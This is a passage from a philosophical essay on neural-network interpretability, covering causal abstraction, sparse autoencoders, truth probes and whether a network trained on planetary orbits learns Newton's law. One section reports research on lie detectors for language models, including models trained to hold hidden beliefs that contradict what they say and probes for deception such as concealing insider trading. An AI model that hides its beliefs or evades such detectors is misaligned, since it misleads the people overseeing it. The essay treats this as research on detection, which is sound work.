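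Bunge could answer that a factual interpretation is not a model in the logician's sense, and that a semantic axiom specifies that Q represents electric charge. Putnam replied to such proposals that they are just more theory. The axiom is one more sentence, and its words "represents" and "charge" need interpreting too. He gave the same reply to causal theories of reference.

David Lewis objected in 1984 that this reply misses what a causal theory claims. On such a theory, causation itself fixes reference, and the sentence "causation fixes reference" does not have to help. Causation can fix reference even if nobody can define "causation". Lewis seems to be right, but his answer succeeds only if there is a suitable fact to fix reference. Researchers can investigate whether there is one for networks.

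### Matching networks with algorithms

Interpretability researchers often want to know which algorithm a network carries out. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss this question using a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in the first pair, compares those in the second, and checks whether the two results agree.

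A network implements this algorithm, on their account, if some map translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables and changes to the two have matching effects. If τ translates states and ω translates changes, then

τ(network run with change i) = algorithm run with change ω(i).

In a small hand-built example, one unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Their outputs are equal exactly when x₁ and x₂ are equal, so τ can translate "these units agree" as "the first pair matches". Trained networks rarely have such a simple correspondence between units and variables. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, no groups of units corresponded to the algorithm's variables until researchers rotated the activation space, which mixes the units' values reversibly.

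Allowing such transformations raises the question of which ones to allow. Suppose a circuit stores only the final answer and whether the first pair matches. The answer is "yes" exactly when both comparisons give the same result, so these two values determine whether the second pair matches. A map could therefore attribute the second comparison to the circuit, although no part of the circuit stores it separately.

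### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map, the question of which algorithm a network implements has no informative answer. Any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
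- In every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

"Fits" here covers changes that replace a variable's value with one it could take on another input, which are the changes researchers usually test.

The proof works because no layer loses any information about the input, so an unrestricted map can identify the input from the state, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and put the result in a separate coordinate. After a researcher changes that coordinate, the reverse map can return a state that leads to whatever output the algorithm would give. The network needs only enough distinct states for the map to tell inputs apart, much as Newman's argument needed only enough objects.

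Sutter and colleagues trained some of these maps, because proving that such a map exists does not show that anyone could find it. They measured how often the network's output after a change matched the algorithm's. With rotations, the match for a small network on the pairs task was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With flexible non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80 per cent even for networks with random weights.

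They also used language models from the Pythia family, which had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the first or the second name was repeated. With non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, although these models cannot do the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the experiment shows that the problem also arises in cases the theorem does not cover.

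Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that they had trained to use a particular algorithm. The formulas "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" are equivalent, but evaluating them step by step gives different intermediate results. The researchers trained one network to store the intermediate results of the first formula in its second layer. Under rotations, that formula matched perfectly and the other matched about 75 per cent of the time. Under non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared. The same thing happened when they trained a network on the second formula. An unrestricted map therefore could not identify which of the two algorithms a network had been trained to use.

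### Why the limit on the map matters

A rotation can rearrange information but can compute little that is new. If a rotation produces a good match, the network has probably done most of the computation itself. In the largest Pythia model tested, rotations came close to a perfect match only after training, and the match improved roughly as the model's own performance did. The most flexible maps matched nearly perfectly throughout training, so their success was no evidence of what the model had learned.

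Researchers cannot safely use only linear maps, because some networks may encode variables in ways that no linear map can read. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in onion-like layers, where the size of each symbol's vector gives its position. Sutter and colleagues therefore describe a dilemma in which linear maps may miss what is there, while unrestricted maps find whatever the researcher proposes. They lean towards linear maps for the Pythia models but admit that they cannot formally justify this. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned some of the task themselves.

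*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead by linking causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, information about the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Allowing only simple maps therefore reduces the number of spurious ones but does not eliminate them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the maps between a given detailed model and a given abstract one are not unique, so a limit on complexity may leave more than one.

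A more promising test is whether a map works on new cases. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even the non-linear map failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, it still worked perfectly and the rotation worked fairly well. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned facts about particular names, whereas the map for the trained model relied on something the network treats alike for all names. This is a real difference between the networks, and it does not depend on a prior preference for linear maps. However, the evidence comes from one model size and one task.

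### How far feature dictionaries agree

In these experiments, a researcher proposes an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Feature dictionaries start from the network's activity instead, so one might hope that different dictionaries would converge on the same features. The usual method is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

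x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

The directions d are the dictionary's features, and the numbers f, most of which are zero, measure how active each feature is. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of the two dictionaries one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if the weights that detect it and the weights that write it back each had a similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's, where 1 means the same direction. With dictionaries of about 32,000 features on the small model Pythia 160M, 42 per cent of the features were shared. With about 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent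 were shared. When they trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model could describe it well enough to predict where it would be active. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and no comparably clear description. Each dictionary therefore seems to leave out interpretable features that another would include.

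The amount of agreement depends on the method. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased it and larger dictionaries reduced it. Agreement was higher for an older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total activity of the features, than for the newer type, which keeps a fixed number active. Earlier studies of the older type, with smaller dictionaries, had reported that more than 90 per cent of features on GPT-2 were shared.

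#### Whether the features are basic units

Even if two dictionaries agreed completely, their features might not be the network's basic units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, require such units to be unique, complete and indivisible. To test completeness, they added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Some additions improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features for GPT-2 had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the closest features in a dictionary of 768 had a similarity to it of only about 0.3.

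One test of whether features are indivisible is to train a second dictionary on the features of a first. In one such experiment, a feature for Albert Einstein divided into features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. The second dictionary's 2,304 entries accounted for 55 per cent of the variation among the first's 49,152 features. Given a list of such components, a language model picked the matching feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

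Leask and colleagues attribute this partly to the preference for few active features. For the coloured shapes that Elhage and colleagues used to compare codes, a dictionary with one feature for each combination is larger than one with separate features for colours and shapes, but it can describe a blue square with one active feature instead of two. It therefore scores better in training without finding anything more basic. This argument is convincing for coloured shapes but less clear for Einstein, since 45 per cent of the variation among the features remains unexplained. The part of the Einstein feature that its components don't explain may be what distinguishes him from other famous German scientists.

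#### Attempts to improve agreement

Researchers have since looked for more stable methods. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the quick calculation of which features are active with a separate optimisation for each input. Relative to the average of six standard methods, agreement between different dictionaries rose by 17.6 per cent for the features' directions and by 35.9 per cent for how active the features are. The method also recovered the true features almost perfectly in 16 artificial settings where the researchers knew them. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes some of the instability to standard autoencoders using separate weights to detect features and to reconstruct the network's activity from them. It reports better agreement on the language model Gemma 2 2B after aligning the two sets of weights.

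Agreement between runs of a method is weaker evidence than recovery of known features, because the runs can agree by repeating the same arbitrary choice. A librarian who always shelves books by colour will produce the same order each time, but the order reveals little about their subjects.

Similar directions may not have similar effects either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing matched features changes a model's output in the same way. In the image model DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. It is still unknown whether a feature that passes would also get the same label in both dictionaries. Conversely, some causal findings can be stable when features are not. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physical equations, reports that its measure of where causal effects are concentrated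 stayed stable across networks trained from different starting weights, even though dictionaries for a single network differed.

### The realist response

A realist can accept all these results and still hold that one mapping is correct. Lewis does so by appealing to natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. Being red is fairly natural, unlike being either red or located in Lima. On his view, a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use, which rules out Newman's relation between the teapot, the Moon and Lima. For networks, realists can add that the mapping should be simple and pick out differences that the network uses.

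One reason to prefer linear maps does not depend on the researcher's convenience. Units in the next layer begin by computing weighted sums, so they can extract a linearly encoded variable in one step. A variable that only a deep non-linear map can extract may be unavailable to the rest of the network.

The main difficulty is identifying error. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the algorithm for pairs except that it treats one pair of different objects as matching. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents this pair, but a second algorithm that includes the exception fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network makes no mistake. The badly lit horse raises the same problem. To find an error, one has to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well, and a critic can say that this preference comes from the investigator.

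Geiger and colleagues suggest that it could be justified if the larger system tends to correct such responses, or if simpler algorithms generally lead to better predictions. Both are factual conditions, and neither is guaranteed to hold. For example, a model whose weights no longer change may have nothing that corrects it.

Even a complete answer to this difficulty would determine only which algorithm the network follows, not what the network represents. The three-state device has a simple and natural interpretation as a model of traffic lights and another as a model of crop rotations, so only a connection outside the device, such as a cable to a junction, can make it a model of one rather than the other. Similarly, it is natural to interpret a language model as representing either cities or texts about cities. Realists therefore still need to appeal to causes or a history of selection, as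 theories of content do.

### The structuralist response

Structuralists give up the claim that a network's states have a unique subject matter, and hold that only the relations among the states are determinate. This fits some of the evidence well. Rotating a network's activity space changes the numbers in its vectors but not the similarities between them, so the similarities are more plausibly facts about the network than any particular list of features is.

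In Bunge's terms, structuralism keeps something like sense and drops reference. A state's relations to other states would take the place of a construct's logical ancestry and progeny, but the state would not be about any definite class of things.

Few machine-learning researchers seem to state such a view explicitly. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) classified the assumptions in five papers and judged that three treat structures as human constructions and none treats them as existing independently in nature. Because one person classified only five papers, this is at most weak evidence about the field.

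Newman's objection applies directly to structuralism. If any set of pairs counts as a relation, the claim that a network's states have a certain structure is nearly empty. Structuralists can avoid this by counting only causal relations, such as the effect of one state on the next layer. But they then need to know which relations are causal, and that requires knowledge of the relations themselves, not just their pattern. Their position becomes a cautious realism about what happens inside the network that leaves open what the network's states are about. This may be defensible, but it cannot support a claim that a state is wrong about Warsaw.

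### The deflationary response

The philosopher Frances Egan argues that content need not be one of the facts that explain how a system works. On her account, a computational theory specifies a mathematical function that a mechanism computes. Investigators then add an interpretation in everyday terms, which she calls a gloss, to connect the mathematics with the ability they want to explain. For example, David Marr's theory of vision describes a filter that responds to sharp changes in light intensity. Saying that the filter represents edges is useful because we want to know how people see objects. In a different environment, the same filter could compute the same function but deserve a different gloss.

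On the deflationary view, "Texas" is a helpful label for some of the features that lead a language model from "Dallas" to "Austin", and no further fact determines whether those features are about the state or about texts that mention it. An investigator interested in geography might choose the state, and one interested in word prediction the texts. The view explains why researchers can use such labels productively while disagreeing about theories of content.

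Egan's view does not imply that all labels are equally good. Researchers found a simple code in Othello-GPT when they labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Egan can explain this by saying that "mine" and "yours" describe the network's mathematics better.

Egan's account requires a definite answer about which functions the network's parts compute. The two formulas in the experiment by Sutter and colleagues give the same output for every input, so the function of the whole network is clear, but the functions of its parts depend on the map. If any map is acceptable, the mathematics is as indeterminate as the content was supposed to be. Egan must therefore limit which maps are admissible, and she needs the realist's reasons to do so. She can still be deflationary about whether a state concerns Texas, but not about everything interpretation involves.

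### Several representations of one fact

Bunge also allowed that one fact may have several representations. A physicist can give a planet's position in different coordinates, or describe its motion with either Newton's equations or Hamilton's. These descriptions use different constructs but refer to the same planet, and one can translate between them.

Newman and Putnam raise the possibility that one structure fits several things and that nothing in the structure favours any of them. This is the opposite of Bunge's cases, in which several constructs represent one thing. The referent stays the same there, because physicists who change coordinates are still describing the same thing. Changing the mapping for the three-state device, however, changes its subject from traffic to farming.

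The disagreement between feature dictionaries is closer to Bunge's kind. Two dictionaries for the same layer describe the same activation vectors, as two coordinate systems describe the same position. One may describe a vector as "blue" plus "square" and another as "blue square", and both may be correct. The comparison with coordinate systems is not exact, because each dictionary leaves some of the activity unexplained, and one may include what another leaves out. It also holds only if the features are the researcher's means of description. If each feature is supposed to be something in the network with its own content, two dictionaries that share 30 per cent of their features give conflicting lists of what the network represents.

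## Whether a trained model holds propositions or amounts to a theory

Even a complete and undisputed dictionary of a network's features would be only a list. In Bunge's semantics, truth belongs to propositions, and a theory is a set of propositions that includes everything its members entail. Romero writes this as T = {s : A → s}, where A is the set of axioms and s is any statement that follows from them. A theory must also represent its subject, which it does through models. A trained network could meet one of these requirements and fail another.

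### From concepts to propositions

A proposition applies a predicate to its arguments, so a network that holds one must encode which concept applies to which, not just which concepts are present. Features for Paris, France and capital cities could all be active whether a language model is processing "Paris is the capital of France", "Paris is not the capital of France" or "Is Paris the capital of France?" Williams and colleagues consider it an open question how the vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for facts.

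Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives practical reasons for going beyond concepts. If the concepts of killing and of humans are active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition is not enough to predict what the system will do, because it may treat a war as something that has happened, as a goal, or as a supposition in an if–then argument. Philosophers call belief, desire and supposition *propositional attitudes*, and Bunge's constructs do not include them. If Anna believes that 7 is prime and Ben doubts it, they are thinking of the same proposition, which is true regardless of what they think.

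Chalmers's long-term goal is a program that would list a system's attitudes as they change, which he calls thought logging. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and a probability of 0.8 for the proposition that moving the queen to f8 will win. He reviews four existing methods, none of which comes close to producing such a log.

Researchers use causal tracing to look for where a model stores a fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) gave the model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted its activity at the tower's name, so that it stopped answering "Paris". They then restored the original activity piece by piece and found that a middle layer was especially important for recovering the answer. By changing the weights there, they got the model to place the tower in Rome and to advise visitors to fly to that city. But Chalmers reports that an edited model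 does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower, and that such models handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. Changing a proposition that a model holds should change its response to every sentence that designates the proposition, so these edits seem to change something closer to the wording.

Probes can also target whole propositions. Belinda Li and colleagues (2021) trained probes to read from a model's state whether, in a short story, the key is in the chest. Such a probe covers only the propositions its makers chose in advance. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) went further, using one probe for names, another for countries, and a third to find which name goes with which country. The third probe works because the vectors for a name and its country share their values in one small part of the activation space. With all three probes, the researchers could recover,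 for example, that Greg lives in Italy. This method comes closest to finding a proposition in Bunge's sense, since it recovers a predicate's arguments and their pairing. However, the researchers supplied the predicate "lives in" and the kinds of argument it takes.

Sparse autoencoders don't need such a list, but no dictionary could have a separate feature for every proposition. Reasoning text already consists of sentences, though Chalmers cites evidence that models' explanations of their answers are often inaccurate.

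Whether a trained model holds propositions depends partly on what a proposition is. Chalmers mentions a view on which a proposition is the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, in which it is true. On this view, a mouse's internal map can have true or false content without a subject or predicate. A network state could have such content too, even if nobody could divide it into parts. Bunge could not adopt this view without changing his account of reference, because he derives a proposition's reference class from the arguments of its predicate.

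### Directions that separate true statements from false ones

Some researchers skip the parts of propositions and look for a difference between a model's states for true and false statements. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) did this without labelling any statements as true. They paired each statement with its negation and searched for a probe that gave the two suitable probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimising

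[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalizes setting both to one half. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) instead trained a probe on statements that people had labelled true or false.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that both methods fail to generalise in basic ways. Probes trained on ordinary statements often did little better than guessing, or worse, on the same kinds of statement with "not" added. They also made the conceptual objection that many properties other than truth meet the conditions used by the method without labels. If most people would assert a statement, they would usually not assert its negation, so a probe for what most people would say could score just as well.

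Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation for the trouble with negation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found two directions in the models' activity that separate true statements from false ones, but negation reverses the order of true and false along one of them. An invented example with two numbers shows what happens to a probe that adds them and classifies a statement as true when the sum is positive.

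| Statement | Truth value | State | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 3 |
| Paris is in Italy | false | (−1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in Italy | true | (1, −2) | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 1 |

The probe classifies both ordinary statements correctly and both negations incorrectly. A probe that uses only the first number classifies all four correctly, but the ordinary statements alone give no reason to prefer it. The failure therefore did not show that the models lacked a general distinction between true and false statements. The better probe does not show that the distinction concerns truth either, since the four statements would get the same classifications if the distinction concerned what people commonly say.

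### Standards for belief

Levinstein and Herrmann went on to ask what a good probe would have to find. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they propose four standards for treating an internal state as something like a belief:

- Accuracy: the state usually matches the truth on matters the model is in a position to know about.
- Coherence: it respects logical relations, so that the model does not treat a statement and its negation as both true.
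- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects, so that one probe can read it for geography and chemistry alike.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

The last standard resembles Harding's condition of use. Her conditions are relative to a task and do not require uniformity. Uniformity fits Bunge's scheme well, because truth is the same relation for every factual proposition.

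Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on realistic cases of deception, such as concealing insider trading. The probes ranked deceptive responses above honest ones in 96 to 99.9 per cent of comparisons. But such a probe may respond to the topic or tone of the text, or to an intention to mislead, rather than to what the model takes to be true.

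Two studies tried to separate these possibilities. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and checked for those beliefs in their reasoning text and on new tasks. When he prompted 31 ordinary open-weight models to lie, all four of his detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the three detectors that used internal activity or output probabilities did much worse. The fourth, which judged the reasoning text, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in such text. He concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

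von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when they had to distinguish right from wrong answers given by the same character. This exposes an ambiguity in the whole approach. If a model plays someone who thinks the Moon landings were faked, its state might represent the landings as fake, or it might represent that the character thinks so. The second content is true.

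Behavioural evidence better supports the view that models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well one can predict a model's outputs by assuming it has a certain underlying belief. This worked well for highly capable models and generally improved with capability. The result supports attributing beliefs to models as a way to predict what they do, but it does not show whether a single state inside the model plays the role of the belief, which is what the probes were meant to find.

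### Partial truth and confidence

A probability that a probe reads from a model is different from a degree of truth. Bunge held that factual propositions can be partly true, and he defined the degree of truth of a statement about a quantity as one minus its relative error. If a town has 10,000 inhabitants, the statement that it has 9,000 is off by a tenth and so has a truth value of 0.9. A model might give that statement a probability of only 0.02 because it spreads its confidence over many possible numbers. It might also give a probability of 0.9 to the proposition that the town is in Spain when it is in Portugal.

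Confidence and partial truth behave differently under negation. A model that gives "the town has 9,000 inhabitants" a probability of 0.02 should give its negation 0.98. But the statement's degree of truth is 0.9 and its negation's is 1, so the two do not add up to 1. The first term in the formula used by Burns and colleagues therefore suits confidence but would be wrong for partial truth.

Further training can change the model's confidence but not the degree of truth, which depends only on the proposition and the town. Training for confidence also doesn't automatically reward partial truth. The usual error formula depends only on the probability the model gives the correct token, so a model that puts all its probability on 9,999 does no better than one that puts it all on 3.

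### Deduction

Closure under deduction is too strict a standard for anyone's beliefs. A geometer who accepts Euclid's axioms has not thought of most of the theorems that follow from them. The set of theorems, unlike her beliefs, is closed because it is a construct. A fairer test for a network is whether it can derive the obvious consequences of what it has stored.

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models failed one of the simplest such tests. They trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. Afterwards the models could not say who had composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and they gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to name a real celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, it was right in 79 per cent of cases, but when they gave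 it the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right in only 33 per cent.

Bunge defines sense so that two statements that entail each other have the same sense. "Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" and "*Abyssal Melodies* is by Hawthorne" entail each other and have the same referents, so they designate constructs with the same meaning. A model that can produce only one of them has stored something tied to word order. Chalmers gives an example of the same asymmetry, in which a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but does not list it among Rome's towers.

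The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so they could make the inference. Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that models still reversed statements much better when they were in the prompt than when the models had learned them through ordinary fine-tuning, and that adding the models' own inferences to the training data helped. LLaDA, a 2025 model that learns to fill in masked words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one, beat GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse. The original questions no longer test current models well because articles about the study state some of the answers in both directions. A model that writes out its reasoning can also recall candidates one by one and check them, much as people recite the alphabet to find which letter comes before Q.

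Contradictions create a harder problem for calling a model a theory. In classical logic, a statement and its negation together entail every statement. A language model will assert that the Moon landings happened and, when playing a conspiracy theorist, that they did not. If we collected everything it can assert and closed the set under deduction, the resulting theory would contain every statement and so describe nothing. Someone who thinks a model holds a theory must therefore say which of its assertions belong to the theory, which brings back the unsolved problem of finding its beliefs.

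### Black boxes and mechanisms

Scientific theories represent their subjects in more or less detail. In *A General Black Box Theory* (1963), Bunge discussed theories that link a system's inputs to its outputs without describing what happens in between. Classical thermodynamics, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without referring to molecules. Statistical mechanics derives the same relations from the underlying mechanism, the motion of molecules. Bunge accepted both kinds of theory as science but thought that only those that describe the mechanism explain. Romero agrees, writing that to explain a thing is to reveal the mechanisms that operate in it.

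The laws of planetary motion give a similar contrast. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a force,

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law covers falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not. Newton offered no account of how the force crosses empty space, so his theory is itself a black box in that respect.

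### A network trained on planetary orbits

In July 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues used this contrast to test a trained network in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the bodies' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They left out the planets' pull on each other, which is very small. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as a vocabulary, so that a network with 109 million weights could learn to predict the next position as a language model predicts the next word.

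The network predicted very well, with an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at a hundred steps.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had progressed from Kepler's description of orbits to Newton's law of gravitation. They trained it a little further to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at one per cent of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to look for the law its predictions followed. This produced a different formula for each of five samples.

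| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) · 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three omit the distance. For comparison, the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the force from the most similar known cases. The program recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the procedure can find the law when the predictions follow it.

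A broader test supported the same conclusion. As with Othello, Vafa and colleagues trained copies of the network on small, arbitrary tasks. This time they used 100 tasks, whose answers depended only on the Newtonian state of the system, meaning its masses, relative positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

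The paper concludes that the network behaves as if it had pieced together separate rules of thumb for different tasks. The poor predictions support this better than the formulas do, because a program that has to return a formula will return one even for predictions that follow no law. The table is therefore good evidence that the network lacks Newton's law, but only weak evidence that it contains five other laws.

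The researchers also tested three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one the orbits of five planets, with 450 positions apiece, and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying what the numbers represented. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining points were poor, and the recovered formulas were simpler but still wrong. The models have processed many texts that state Newton's law and could surely quote it, but in this small test they did not recognise a case of it. Physics students can fail in the same way.

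### Whether the test asks for the right thing

The network may have lacked the planets' masses, but this does not explain the result. A planet's positions barely depend on its own mass, because Newton's force and the planet's resistance to acceleration are both proportional to that mass, and the two cancel. A network can therefore predict orbits well without encoding a planet's mass, but it cannot calculate the force without it. The comparison method had the advantage of receiving the masses directly. However, Vafa and colleagues supplied two values of the force in every test system, from which the network could have worked out the constant factors. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals the masses. It did no better, and the formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

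Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that the extra training destroys what it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and found that training on the force greatly changed the network's deeper layers. The network stopped using quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied instead on constants such as mass. This agrees with the three formulas that contain a mass but no distance. When they kept the network's weights fixed and fitted a linear probe to its states, the probe's readings followed an inverse-square law even for systems outside the training range. The correlations were above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after extra training.

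They report similar results for simulated fluids. In one simulation, the true internal energy is 1.5 times the pressure, and a formula fitted to the probe's readings gave 1.48 times. In a simulated supernova, the network had not learned to predict the flow and the linear probe failed, but extra training still gave apparently accurate energies. Extra training can therefore make a test too lenient as well as too strict.

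Like other probe results, this one doesn't show whether the network uses the information. The extra training is a more demanding test, because the network must use the force in a new task after a few examples. A theory should pass such a test, since applying a law to new problems is much of what physicists do with it. But a fair version would have to leave the network's existing knowledge intact.

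### Kepler networks and Newton networks

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original network lacked Newton's law and attribute this partly to dividing positions into bins. Each bin starts training with a random vector, so the network initially has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Even after training, a linear probe for position reached an R² of only 0.86, and the vectors for the points of a circular orbit formed a fuzzy cloud. Without an accurate map, the network could not compute the distances it needed to calculate the force.

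They therefore gave new networks the coordinates as plain numbers. They also added noise to the training inputs, because otherwise small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. The new networks predicted better than the best networks that used binned coordinates. What the new networks encoded depended on how many past positions they could use.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
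|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a hundred positions, a network can fit an ellipse to the past and continue the curve, as Kepler would. With two, it cannot identify the ellipse in this way. But two are enough for Newton, because over a short interval Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt².

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach at constant velocity, and the last adds the effect of the acceleration a, which is the force divided by the mass.

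The same equation suggests some caution about the force probe. If a network's state contains the two past positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, a linear probe can compute the acceleration by subtraction, even if the network never computed a force. Recovering the force's strength is better evidence than recovering its direction, because such a subtraction doesn't yield the strength. An intervention would be better evidence still if changing the encoded force produced the matching change in the orbit.

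Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for understanding a system. Their Kepler networks predicted better over many steps than their Newton networks, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. They expect a Newton network to do better in situations unlike anything in its training, but call this speculation. The researchers also supplied the decisive part of the theory themselves. They knew that in Newton's mechanics the next position depends only on the current one and the one before, and they built this into the network by limiting its inputs.

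### Whether a network can hold a theory implicitly

The Newton networks never output an equation. Liu and colleagues call what the probes found implicit knowledge, and they point out that researchers have to know what to look for. Chalmers distinguishes active attitudes from dispositional ones, such as his belief that Paris is the capital of France, which he holds even while asleep. He suggests that a network's weights could hold dispositional attitudes while its activity holds active ones. If so, a network could have a theory in its weights without ever outputting it.

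This risks making theories too common. A cyclist leans into a bend at the right angle without holding a theory of mechanics, although her behaviour fits one. Chalmers deliberately uses a broad notion of attitude, on which even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has the target temperature as its goal. That notion suits his purpose of predicting what systems do, but we can't use it to distinguish a system that holds a theory of heat from one that only responds to heat.

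Generality would be a better criterion. A physicist who holds Newton's law can use it to find an orbit from a force, a force from an orbit, or the mass of a star from the motion of its planet. If a network used one encoding of force in all these tasks, it would have something that works as the law does, even without a formula. The uniformity standard for beliefs requires much the same thing. The original orbit network failed this test, though the worry about extra training applies to that result. Researchers could give the force task to a Newton network, keep its existing weights fixed, and measure how many examples it needs to learn the task.

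### Theory, instrument or object of theory

Unlike a theory, the orbit network has no axioms from which anyone could derive its predictions, and nothing in it corresponds to a semantic axiom that states what a quantity represents. There is some case for calling it a theory, because under the convention that matches bins with coordinates, its outputs designate propositions about where a planet will be, and these can be more or less true. But nobody calls an almanac a theory, although it also lists future positions, which astronomers derived from a theory.

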